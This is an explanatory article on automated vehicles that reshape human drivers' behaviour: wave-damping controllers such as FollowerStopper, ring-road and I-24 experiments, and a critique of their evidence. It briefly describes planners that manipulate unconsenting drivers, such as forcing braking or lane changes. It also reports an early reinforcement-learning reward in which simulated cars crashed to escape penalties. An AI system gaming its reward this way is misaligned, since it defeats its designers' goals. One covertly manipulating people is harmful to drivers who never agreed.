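# When an automated vehicle may reshape human drivers' behavior for collective benefit

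## How one car changes the way others drive

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software controls the speed, and sometimes the steering, with or without a person supervising. These vehicles share the road with human drivers, which engineers call mixed traffic. People adjust their driving to the vehicles around them. They brake when the car in front brakes, close the gap when it pulls away, and usually give way when another vehicle moves into their lane. The software in one vehicle therefore partly determines how the people around it drive.

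Engineers have started to use this influence deliberately. Some have put a few speed-controlled cars into traffic to smooth out jams. Others have written influence-aware planners, software that predicts how a nearby driver will respond to each possible manoeuvre and uses those predictions to choose one. Most of the people affected are third parties, meaning road users who are neither in the automated vehicle nor its operator, and who have not agreed to its influence. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the influence physically works, and much of it consists of one driver following another.

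### Following the car ahead

On a single lane, a driver mainly chooses a speed based on the car in front. Researchers call this car-following. They describe it with the two cars' speeds and the gap, which is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The time gap is the gap divided by the follower's speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of the field, puts the usual human time gap at one to two seconds.

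One standard formula for a follower's acceleration is

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the follower's speed, $\eta$ the gap at a standstill and $t_h$ the time gap the follower aims for. The first term corrects a gap that is too long or too short. The second matches the speed of the car ahead. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strong each correction is, and real drivers and real sensors add a delay to both.

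Suppose the car in front slows from 50 km/h to 48. The driver behind reacts a little late, so the gap shrinks. To open it again, that driver has to go slower than the car in front, perhaps 47 km/h. The next driver then faces a drop of 3 km/h instead of 2, also reacts late, and slows even more, though none of them has made an obvious driving mistake.

Korbmacher and colleagues distinguish local stability from string stability. A following car is locally stable if it settles back to its proper speed and gap once the leader drives steadily. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. Local stability does not guarantee string stability. In a simpler model, where drivers respond only to the gap, string stability requires a time gap at least twice as long as the time a driver takes to correct speed. A driver following at 1.5 seconds would have to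 correct within 0.75 seconds, which is a short time for a person.

### A jam on an empty circle

When disturbances do grow, they can become a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road as each driver brakes and accelerates in turn. Drivers often find no accident or roadworks at the end of one. The usual explanation used to be a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp, a tunnel or a dip in the road.

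*Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which a jam formed on a road with no bottleneck. Twenty-two cars drove around a flat, single-lane circle 230 metres in circumference. They set off evenly spaced at about 30 km/h, and the drivers had only to follow the car ahead safely and try to hold their cruising speed. Traffic flowed at first, but small differences in spacing appeared and grew. About three minutes in, five cars were standing in a jam while the rest moved freely at around 40 km/h. The jam travelled backwards around the circle at roughly 20 km/h, the same speed that researchers have measured for jams on real highways, as drivers accelerated away from the front and others arrived at the back.

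Whether this happens depends on the density of cars. In the same series of experiments, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2007), in *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, saw no jam with 20 cars on the circle and jams with 22 and 23. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the test with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, could either flow freely or jam with 28 to 30, and jammed with more. This is why Sugiyama and colleagues call a bottleneck only a trigger. It raises the density past the critical value, and the drivers' reactions then cause the jam.

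The circular track was artificial, and the instructions were demanding. With 22 cars on 230 metres, each driver had a gap of six or seven metres, or about 0.8 seconds at 30 km/h, which is shorter than most people choose. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were difficult and say that a longer circuit would have made them easier. The Japanese experiments also suggest that density is not the only factor, and that the way people drive, or even the way one person drives, can temporarily suppress a wave. On the first day in the stadium, the drivers were extremely cautious, and speed fluctuations did not rise with density as they did on the second day. In the 23-car run on the smaller circle, a single slow car dissolved the jam, although it soon came back.

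Tests on open roads also show disturbances growing. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (2014), Jiang, Hu and colleagues sent 25 cars in single file down a 3.2-kilometre stretch of road in Hefei, China, behind a leader who held a steady speed. Towards the back of the line, speeds swung by more than 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some of the rear cars stopped altogether. The swings grew quickly over the first cars and more slowly further back. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the concave growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2015) reports the same pattern in vehicle trajectories from multilane highways. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) found circular and straight tracks equivalent for studying this growth.

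Jiang and colleagues note that some traffic engineers still believe every jam has a bottleneck, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose cause nobody has looked hard enough to find. The disagreement matters because a well-driven automated car can stop drivers' reactions from magnifying a slowdown but can't add road space where a lane ends.

### Cruise control is not neutral

A designer might hope to avoid these questions by building a car that doesn't affect how other people drive. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows automatically to keep a gap to the car ahead, seems to fit that description. Millions of drivers use it without thinking about the people behind them.

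Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted the formula above, with a delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings, and all fourteen fits came out string unstable. Leaving the delay aside, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give works out for this formula as

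$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2$$

None of the fourteen settings exceeds 0.9 with Gunter and colleagues' fitted values. The cars correct their speed too weakly for the gaps they keep, and a sensor delay generally makes this problem worse.

The team then lined up seven identical cars on cruise control behind a leader, which slowed from 50 mph to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The initial 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so the calculations may understate the problem. In simulations with that model, the longest gap setting considerably slowed this growth, so a driver who picks the short setting also affects the drivers behind.

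Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the system's slow response to a commercial choice by manufacturers, who tune it for a smooth, comfortable ride. One set of track tests they review measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds.

Whether cruise control performs worse than human drivers is less settled. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers alongside the commercial systems, so they caution that the systems might still do better. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on a single electric car, found that even an unstable system could damp some disturbances in moderate-length lines of cars. Korbmacher and colleagues, however, conclude that current systems often do worse than people.

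Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, arguing that human drivers spread disturbances out until they fade, while cruise control turns the same disturbances into waves. They attribute this to the way people vary their time gaps. Above a critical speed of roughly 24 km/h, drivers' longer gaps lengthen disproportionately, and the extra distance lets the next driver respond gently to a slowdown. In their simulations, a line of cruise-control cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as a line of human drivers.

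That is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings. Zhou and colleagues also draw on a 25-car platoon in Hefei, and Rui Jiang is an author of both papers, yet in the 2014 analysis speed swings grow towards the back. Part of the difference is that the teams looked for different things. Swings can grow from car to car without forming a clear backward-moving band, and Zhou and colleagues show that no such band appeared in one selected run at about 39 km/h. They only simulated the cruise-control line, using one calibrated system for every car. Even in the calmest scenario, the root-mean-square acceleration of that line is above 6 m/s², which is as hard as emergency braking, so the fuel figures are a poor guide to real roads. The study also leaves out lane changes and mixed fleets. It gives good reason to doubt that replacing people with today's cruise control smooths traffic, but it is much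 weaker evidence that human drivers don't create waves on their own.

Every car affects the drivers behind it. Any rule for keeping a gap, including one a manufacturer chose for comfort, either amplifies or dampens disturbances before they reach the next driver. Other drivers bear this effect even if the manufacturer chooses not to consider it.

The effect of such a rule depends on how many cars follow it. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on a stretch of road that are automated and under the control scheme in question, so a car with ordinary cruise control does not count towards the rate for a wave-damping scheme. Korbmacher and colleagues cite two early simulations in which jams almost disappeared when 20% of cars had cruise control, but those simulated controllers performed better than the ones later sold. A ring of about twenty cars with one under control represents a penetration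 rate of about 5%, so about nineteen of every twenty drivers who feel the effect are outside the scheme.

### What the influence is for

Nobody designed the car to make the seventh driver back brake hard, but a side effect like this cruise-control wave can quite easily become deliberate. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes lane-keeping assistance, felt through the steering, that led drivers to speed and so cancelled its safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the assistance above the speed limit, drivers settled near the limit without being aware of why. The paper adds that an automated car could choose its actions to bring about a desired change in the driver of another vehicle. A manufacturer that knows its cruise control amplifies waves and ships it anyway is also more to blame than one that never measured the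 effect.

Automated cars can deliberately change the overall flow of traffic without targeting any particular driver. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) simulate the stadium circle with some connected automated cars in it. A traffic authority sets a target speed for those cars based on traffic density, and the other drivers adapt. The authority has to decide how much throughput to give up for smoothness. Drivers may value the two differently, and better mathematics would not remove the need to choose between them.

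An automated car can also target one driver, based on an estimate of what that driver wants. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If the estimated speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second (about 83 km/h), the car slows down near a suitable opening in the next lane to block the driver, who then moves over.

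Whether a car influences one driver or the general flow of traffic doesn't determine who benefits. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) simulates a car that needs to change lanes beside a human driver. A "selfish" version saves its passengers time by accelerating into a small gap in front of the driver and scaring them into braking. A "courteous" version, whose software also takes the other driver's inconvenience into account, slows and merges behind. But a manoeuvre aimed at one person can also benefit everyone else on the road, and a general effect on the flow could in principle favour the company's own customers.

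### Three cars to judge

The gap-keeping car is the mildest case. It holds a steady speed and lets the gap ahead grow and shrink, which weakens the stop-and-go wave that reaches the cars behind. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) tested cars of this kind on a ring in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. The car affects every driver behind it, especially the next one, who may be eager to drive closer. Smoother traffic is supposed to benefit them all.

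An automated car needs to merge into a lane that has no comfortable opening. Its planner predicts that a particular driver will brake if the car moves over, so the car moves over. Its passengers benefit, but the driver who brakes loses a little time, may be rattled, and may never know that the car's plan depended on their braking.

The speed-holding car does not speed up when a speeding driver follows close behind. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2023) simulates a similar case, in which an automated car with one car ahead of it and an aggressive driver behind adjusts its own motion to cap the follower's speed and lengthen the follower's gap. The paper reports that the method was effective in 100 simulated trials, using the follower's jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) as the measure of aggression. The intended benefit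 here is other people's safety, and the driver being held back would very likely refuse if asked.

A road authority, the public body legally responsible for running a road and controlling its traffic, can slow the same driver with a sign, which the driver can read and complain to somebody about. When a carmaker's software update slows the driver instead, the driver by default gets no notice and has nobody to complain to. Which of these three things may a vehicle's designer do to people who never agreed to it, and on whose authority?

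## Designing a car that damps a traffic wave

The gap-keeping car can weaken a stop-and-go wave just by driving at the right steady speed. Most of the engineering goes into finding that speed and deciding what the car should do when holding it would be unsafe.

### Driving at the average speed

A driver in a stop-and-go wave accelerates, catches the next queue, brakes and waits. A driver who held the average of those speeds would cover the same distance in the same time and hardly brake. Stern and colleagues designed their automated car on this principle. When the car ahead speeds up towards the next queue, the automated car goes slower and lets a gap open, then uses that gap to keep rolling after the car ahead stops. The driver behind therefore follows a car moving at a nearly constant speed and passes on a much weaker wave.

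Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 8 m/s and ten seconds at 4 m/s. An automated car holding 6 m/s falls 20 metres further back in the first ten seconds and closes that distance in the next ten. It loses no time, but it needs the extra 20 metres, and on a road with several lanes another car may move into that space. If the car ahead stays slow for longer than usual, the gap becomes too short. A practical controller therefore needs a rule for gaps that are too short and some limit on how long the gap can get.

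The mathematics behind the design shows only that a car holding the equilibrium speed, at which evenly spaced traffic would all move together, keeps small disturbances from growing into waves. Removing a wave that has already formed is harder. Stern and colleagues argue that the same car should be able to remove one if the average speed of the traffic in the wave is close to the equilibrium speed, and they tested this with real drivers.

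### The FollowerStopper rule

Their first wave-damping controller (a rule that sets an automated vehicle's speed so that the waves reaching it are weaker when they leave it) is FollowerStopper. It works like ordinary cruise control at a desired speed $U$, except when the gap is too short for the rate at which the car is closing in. Let $s$ be the gap and $c$ the closing speed, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's, or zero if the leader is pulling away. Three boundaries separate short gaps from long ones:

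$$s_k = s_k^0 + \frac{c^2}{2d_k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

The fraction is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the car sheds its closing speed at a steady deceleration $d_k$, and $s_k^0$ is the margin left over at the end. Stern and colleagues used margins of 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, with decelerations of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s². The commanded speed is then

$$v_{\text{cmd}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le s_1 \\[4pt] w\,\dfrac{s - s_1}{s_2 - s_1} & s_1 < s \le s_2 \\[8pt] w + (U - w)\,\dfrac{s - s_2}{s_3 - s_2} & s_2 < s \le s_3 \\[8pt] U & s > s_3 \end{cases}$$

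where $w$ is the leader's speed or $U$, whichever is lower. Beyond the third boundary the car drives at its desired speed. As the gap shrinks towards the second boundary, the command slides down to the leader's speed, and from there it falls to zero at the first.

Take a desired speed of 7.5 m/s, a leader at 4 m/s, and an automated car 12 metres behind at 7 m/s. The closing speed is 3 m/s, so the boundaries lie at 4.5 + 9/3 = 7.5 metres, 5.25 + 9/2 = 9.75 metres and 6 + 9/1 = 15 metres. The gap falls between the second and third boundaries, and the command is

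$$v_{\text{cmd}} = 4 + (7.5 - 4)\,\frac{12 - 9.75}{15 - 9.75} = 5.5 \text{ m/s}$$

The car brakes, but the command is still 1.5 m/s above the leader's speed, so the car lets the gap shrink instead of slowing as much as the leader did. The software repeats the calculation many times a second. If the car had slowed to 5.5 m/s with 10 metres left, the third boundary would have moved in to 8.25 metres and the command would have gone back up to 7.5 m/s. If the gap in the original situation had been only 7 metres, the command would have been to stop.

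When both cars travel at the same speed, the third boundary is 6 metres, whatever that speed is. That is a time gap of 0.8 seconds at 7.5 m/s but only 0.2 seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h). *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (Chou, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem by calculating every situation from which the leader's worst possible behaviour could lead to a collision. The researchers judged the controller safe if safety meant only avoiding contact, but it failed when they also required a time gap of at least 0.4 seconds, the shortest they had found in more than 1,100 miles of human driving. Nobody had physically tested FollowerStopper above 8 m/s at the time, and the researchers concluded that the existing design was not safe enough to deploy.

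Chou and colleagues' modified version moves each of the three boundaries out by the car's own speed multiplied by a time gap (0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 seconds respectively). At 30 m/s, the third boundary moves out by 54 metres. They checked this version only by calculation and simulation. The formula above is the one that ran on the test track, and a designer shouldn't copy it into a motorway car.

### Estimating the average from inside the car

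FollowerStopper needs an external source for its target speed, $U$. An observer outside the car supplied it on the test track, and automated cars further ahead could supply it on a road. Whoever supplies $U$ largely sets the pace for the drivers behind.

The second controller works without outside help. Stern and colleagues call it a PI controller with saturation, after a standard type of industrial controller. It takes $U$ to be the average of the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, which was roughly one lap. It then sets a target slightly above that average if the gap has grown:

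$$v_{\text{target}} = U + 1 \text{ m/s} \times \min\left(\max\left(\frac{s - 7}{23},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

With a gap of 7 metres or less the target is the average itself, and with a gap of 30 metres or more it is 1 m/s faster, which lets the car catch up gradually. At each time step $j$ the controller blends this target with the leader's speed and its own previous command:

$$v^{\text{cmd}}_{j+1} = \beta\left(\alpha\, v_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha)\, v_{\text{ahead}}\right) + (1 - \beta)\, v^{\text{cmd}}_j, \qquad \beta = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha$$

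The weight $\alpha$ is 0 up to a safety distance of at least 4 metres and rises to 1 over the next 2 metres. Very close to the leader, the car simply matches the leader's speed. Once the gap is long enough, the leader's speed drops out of the formula altogether. In the worked example, where FollowerStopper brakes to 5.5 m/s, an averaging controller with a recent average of 6 m/s would move its command towards about 6.2 m/s. (The published safety distance grows when the leader pulls away and not when the car closes in. That looks like a sign error, and anyone reusing the controller should check it.)

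An average of past speeds is a poor estimate when a car has been crawling through a wave, because the average will be low. It also works better on a ring than on a road, because the same cars go round again and a car's last lap is a fair sample of the traffic it is about to meet. On a long road, the last 38 seconds may have little to do with the traffic ahead, and Stern and colleagues say the estimate would have to come from that traffic, for example over a radio link.

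### One controlled car on a ring

The team recreated Sugiyama's circular track with a circumference of 260 metres to fit longer American cars. Twenty-one cars drove in experiments A and B, and 22 in experiment C. Only one car, a University of Arizona research vehicle, ever had its speed controlled, and a trained person steered it throughout. University employees drove the others. A camera in the middle of the circle tracked every car, and a device in each car recorded its fuel use.

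Each run started with everyone driving normally. After a wave had lasted at least 45 seconds, the controlled car switched to FollowerStopper in A and to the averaging controller in C. In B, a trained driver, one of the paper's authors, controlled the speed without software, trying to hold a value that an observer had worked out from the previous lap. The table compares the first period with a wave to the best period under control.

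| Measure | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained human driver | C: averaging controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.1 → 14.5 (−39.8%) | 21.8 → 17.1 (−21.2%) | 26.3 → 20.7 (−21.1%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74.4%) |
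| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

Speed variation here is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds over the period. Throughput is the density of cars multiplied by their average speed. The number of cars on the ring was fixed, so the throughput gain in A came from average speed rising from about 6.3 to 7.2 m/s.

The figures for A come from 55 seconds at the best setting, but the team tried other desired speeds in the same run. They started at 6.5 m/s, which weakened the wave but cut throughput to 1,780 cars an hour, lower than with the uncontrolled wave. Raising the speed to 7.0 and then 7.5 m/s made traffic smoother and faster. At 8.0 m/s the controlled car was faster on average than the traffic ahead, so it kept catching up and slowing down, and the wave returned. Even then, speeds varied about half as much as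 they had without control. When the team went back to 7.5 m/s, the wave died down again, though less completely than the first time. Speed variation was 1.14 m/s, compared with 0.64 earlier, and fuel use was about 30% below its original level, compared with 40% earlier.

A setting 1 m/s too low therefore slowed the other drivers, and one 0.5 m/s too high brought the wave back. The 2.6% loss of throughput at 6.5 m/s is almost the same as the 2.5% loss in experiment C, which Stern and colleagues attribute to the controller's lack of outside information. A second wave also formed while the averaging controller was running, and it took time to die away.

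The choice of comparison also makes C's results look better. In the 161 seconds before its first strong wave, traffic flowed at 2,160 cars an hour, and cars varied their speed less, used less fuel and braked hard less often than in the controlled period. The controller calmed the traffic but did not restore the earlier flow.

Experiment B matters because it tests the driving strategy without the automation. The driver held roughly 14 mph and later 16 mph, with the best results at 16. When the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, hard braking returned to 9.43 events per kilometre, almost exactly its original level. A person with a speedometer and a good estimate of the average speed can damp a wave, at least on this track. Software can hold the speed more steadily than a person, who may get impatient.

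### How much a few runs can support

Stern and colleagues ran each controller once, so nobody can tell whether FollowerStopper's advantage over the averaging controller came from its design, the better speed estimate it received, or chance.

*Tracking vehicle trajectories and fuel rates in phantom traffic jams*, a companion paper by Wu, Stern and colleagues, covers eight other runs with the same setup. In two of them, a driver again switched to holding a steady speed, with different results. Speed variation fell by about 51% in one run, and average speed rose by 10%. In the other, where the instructed speeds were lower, variation fell by only 23% and average speed dropped by 11%. Another run began with 19 cars moving unusually fast, and the organisers radioed the same driver to slow everyone down as a precaution. Speed variation doubled, and they ended the run early for safety. Slowing traffic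 does not in itself damp a wave, and slowing it abruptly makes the wave stronger.

*Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles* reports a field test in which one automated car among 22 human drivers cut total fuel use by up to 20%, close to the results for B and C. McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, simulated ten cars on a 100-metre ring. Giving the human drivers a half-second reaction delay made waves appear much sooner, but one FollowerStopper car still prevented them. Its desired speed was 5% below the traffic's starting speed, and the traffic started out almost perfectly even. The simulation is therefore better evidence that one controlled car in ten can prevent a wave than that it can clear one.

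The instructions to the human drivers also shaped the results. In the first five runs that Wu and colleagues describe, the organisers told drivers only to follow safely, as if in rush-hour traffic. Some left long gaps, and only small waves formed. The organisers then told drivers to emphasise closing any gap that opened, and much larger waves appeared. Stern and colleagues gave their drivers a nearly identical instruction, so that the human drivers wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of one car, but it means the improvements are measured against drivers whom the organisers had asked to drive in a way that produces waves.

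The cautious drivers weren't clearly better off, though. With 21 cars, they averaged 3.15 m/s, against 5.27 m/s for the gap-closers. Wu and colleagues report higher fuel use with the stronger waves, but they measured fuel use per hour. Dividing by average speed gives about 22 litres per 100 km for both groups. Long gaps prevented the waves but made traffic very slow, whereas traffic in the best period in A was both smooth and fast.

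Drivers on the ring couldn't react in some ordinary ways, such as cutting into the gap or passing the controlled car, because there was only one lane and they had orders not to overtake. They knew that one car would switch between manual and automatic control, although the organisers asked them not to guess which mode it was in. The controlled car also drove half a car's width further out than the rest, to leave room for an emergency manoeuvre, and the driver directly behind it had special instructions to treat it as being in the same lane. The drivers had knowingly joined an experiment, so they weren't third parties. The test shows how their driving changed the traffic, but it provides very little evidence of how an unsuspecting driver would respond to a car that lets gaps open for no visible reason.

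### Why one car in 21 stands for 5%

One controlled car in 21 (4.8%) is equivalent to a penetration rate of about 5% on a road only if the controlled cars are evenly spaced. On the ring, a disturbance that leaves the controlled car passes back through twenty human drivers before it reaches the same car again. The equivalent on an endless road is a controlled car in every twenty-first position, each responding to whatever disturbance has grown since the last one.

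Cui, Seibold and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, work out the condition for this to succeed. Let $|F|$ be the factor by which one human driver magnifies a speed fluctuation of a given frequency, and $|G|$ the same factor for the automated car. With one automated car among $n$, disturbances die out in the long run if, at every frequency,

$$|F|^{\,n-1}\,|G| \le 1$$

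Suppose each human driver magnifies a fluctuation by 5%. After twenty drivers, it is 2.7 times its original size, so the automated car must pass on no more than about 38% of it to bring it back to its original size or smaller. After forty drivers, it is seven times as large as it was at the start.

In this model, a single automated car can in principle stabilise any number of human drivers, a result that Cui and colleagues say contradicts common sense. But stability here means only that a disturbance eventually dies out. The disturbance still grows before it reaches the automated car, and no controller setting can prevent that. Real drivers also create new disturbances all the time. When Cui and colleagues added random noise to the model, the disruption grew exponentially with distance behind the automated car. They put the practical limit at between 20 and 40 cars for each automated one,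 so the ring of 21 is a fairly favourable case.

The same reasoning explains why bunching automated cars is harmful. If two of them drive next to each other with forty people behind them, the penetration rate is still 4.8%. In the illustration, the pair can still cancel the growth in the long run, but the last driver in the line now gets a fluctuation seven times its original size. *Cooperative Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020), a numerical study with typical human driving behaviour, found that spreading automated cars evenly worked best and grouping them in a platoon worked worst, and that the difference widened quickly as automated cars became rarer. *Optimal Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (Li, Wang and Zheng, 2020) found that either arrangement could be better, depending on the traffic, though a platoon might be the worst choice when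 human drivers magnify disturbances strongly, as they do in the traffic a wave-damping car is meant for.

Automated cars on a public road would be unevenly spaced. If 5% of cars were automated and randomly scattered along a lane, about 36% of human drivers would have at least twenty other human drivers between them and the nearest automated car ahead, whereas no driver on the ring had more than nineteen. Stern and colleagues warn that uneven spacing may require a higher share of automated cars for the same effect.

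## Measuring whether other drivers gained on an open road

The organisers of the ring experiment chose every driver and recorded every car's fuel use, but the people who might benefit on a motorway are strangers who change lanes and exit as they please. The largest attempt to damp waves among such drivers took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022, when the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, sent 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush. Its members' published claims range from a possible improvement to lower fuel use for everyone on the road.

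### A hundred cars in the morning rush

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a control system with two layers. The upper layer, a central speed planner on a server, estimated how fast traffic was moving along the road and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile phone network. It used speed and position reports that the cars sent every second, along with average speeds from a commercial data firm. The commercial data covered stretches of about half a mile, with all lanes combined, and arrived about three minutes late. A traffic wave moving backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so the planner had to correct the commercial data before using it.

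The lower layer was a controller in each car, which combined the target speed with whatever the car could sense. Ninety-seven of the cars were Nissan Rogues, whose controllers electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel to change the set speed and choose a time gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The controllers could detect whether a vehicle was within roughly 80 metres, but not how far away it was, so they relied on the factory cruise control to keep a safe distance. The team also limited the set speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's current speed, partly to make its behaviour socially acceptable. The top setting was 73 mph, on a road with a 70 mph limit.

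The consortium hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. It trained them to stay in assigned lanes and to switch the controller on whenever they were in them. The organisers split the fleet between two overlapping routes, each about seven miles one way. They had first considered a single loop for all the cars, but worked out that it would probably overload an exit ramp and could back traffic up onto the interstate. The controllers acted only on the westbound side, where the morning congestion forms.

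The test coincided with the opening of I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on tall roadside poles that tracks the vehicles in every lane for about four miles. This gave the team data on drivers who were not in its cars, which few traffic experiments have. But the software loses vehicles at bridges and at the boundaries between groups of cameras, and the average track covers only 18 seconds and 311 metres. That is enough to study a wave, but not to tell whether a particular commuter got to work earlier or later.

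### Training a controller on other people's fuel

The Rogues' controller came from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that score well on a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give the final formula as

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4\,I$$

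where $a$ is the controlled car's acceleration, $v$ its speed and $v_{\text{target}}$ the speed planner's suggestion. $E_i$ is the fuel use of the $i$-th car in a line made up of the controlled car and the simulated human drivers behind it. $I$ is 1 if the gap ahead is too short or too long and 0 otherwise, and the constants set how much each term matters.

Early versions of the formula counted only the controlled car's own fuel. Some simulated cars crashed, which spared them further penalties, and others opened very large gaps. Even when the controlled car saved fuel, the line of traffic as a whole did not. Fuel economy for the whole line rose by 20% once the team also counted the fuel of the 24 drivers behind. At the same stage, however, the team gave the controller more information and a longer planning horizon. The final formula still has no term for other drivers' travel time or comfort,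 which the target speed and the gap limits protect only indirectly.

In a simulated stop-and-go wave, the part of the final controller designed for speeds below 60 mph raised fuel economy by up to 23% and throughput by nearly 3%, while average speed fell by about 2%. In free-flowing traffic, that part reduced speed by more than a quarter, so the team paired it with a separate controller for higher speeds. In another simulation, a lead car replayed a real drive on I-24. When 4% of the cars behind it were controlled, the line travelled 9.1% farther per gallon than a line of simulated human drivers. The simulated road had a single lane, so nobody could cut in.

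### What the cameras recorded

Lee and colleagues are cautious about the results on the road. They had not expected so few controlled cars to remove the waves, and the waves remained. The controllers were switched on and setting the cars' speed 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November.

Lee and colleagues' best example is a wave at about seven o'clock on 16 November. It weakened noticeably behind two cars with engaged controllers, grew again as it passed through four fleet cars whose drivers were in control, and weakened once more when it reached several engaged cars. Later that morning, a patch of high fuel use coincided with a cluster of fleet cars whose controllers were all off. On 17 November there were no such clusters and no comparably large patch. Lee and colleagues call these observations anecdotes and say only that the cars may have made traffic more efficient overall.

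The wave is more persuasive than the patch of high fuel use, because it met engaged, disengaged and engaged cars in turn within a short distance. But the team chose it after looking at the data. A fair test would also count the waves that grew behind engaged cars and those that weakened behind disengaged ones. The patch of high fuel use lay mostly on an uphill stretch, where vehicles burn more fuel anyway. The hill was there on both days, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but drivers' choices about when to use the automation might. Drivers who don't trust it in heavy stop-and-go traffic may switch it off there, so controllers would be off where traffic was worst even if they had no effect on traffic.

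Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project page makes the much bolder claim that the test showed automated cars making up about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and cut fuel use for every vehicle in the stream. Lee and colleagues' results don't establish that. The 5% also overstates the share of automated cars in the test, because a car with its controller off doesn't count toward the penetration rate. If one car in twenty belonged to the fleet, an engagement rate of 38% would leave one controlled car in about 50, and 78% would leave one in about 26. The first day probably fell outside Cui and colleagues' practical limit of 20 to 40 cars for each automated one. Across all five mornings and both directions, only about 1% of the data points the cameras recorded came from the fleet.

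### Close behind a controlled car, and farther back

Jang and colleagues looked for an average effect instead of studying individual waves. They acknowledge that nobody can know what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and that traffic varies too much from day to day to use another day as the baseline. They therefore grouped the vehicles on the road between 7 and 9 a.m. on 16, 17 and 18 November by their distance from the nearest engaged car ahead, in 50-metre steps. Vehicles farther back served as the baseline for those close behind.

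Vehicles close behind an engaged car varied their speed less and burned less fuel per second. For traffic slower than 23 m/s on the morning of 18 November, the team also measured how widely vehicles' speeds and accelerations were scattered. The score was 10.23 within 300 metres of an engaged car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. (It is the determinant of a covariance matrix, which scales with the square of the area that the data cover, so the area itself was about 16% smaller.)

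All this is consistent with wave damping, but the bunching of vehicles in a jam could also explain it. When vehicles bunch together, the nearest controlled car tends to be fewer metres ahead than in free-flowing traffic. Slow vehicles would therefore turn up close behind controlled cars even if the controllers did nothing, and slow vehicles generally burn less fuel per second than fast ones. Jang and colleagues found that average speed was lower close behind cars with engaged controllers. They attribute this to the controlled cars driving slowly to open up gaps, which may be right, but bunching would produce the same pattern. The team could check by sorting vehicles by their distance from fleet cars whose controllers were off. If the pattern looked the same, the controllers would not be its cause.

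Measuring fuel per second makes the problem worse. Suppose one vehicle travels at 10 m/s and burns 1 gram of fuel a second, while another travels at 9 m/s and burns 0.9 grams a second. The second burns 10% less per second, but both burn 0.1 grams per metre, so they use the same amount of fuel over the same distance. Lee and colleagues mapped fuel per metre, which avoids this error, but they didn't estimate savings from their maps.

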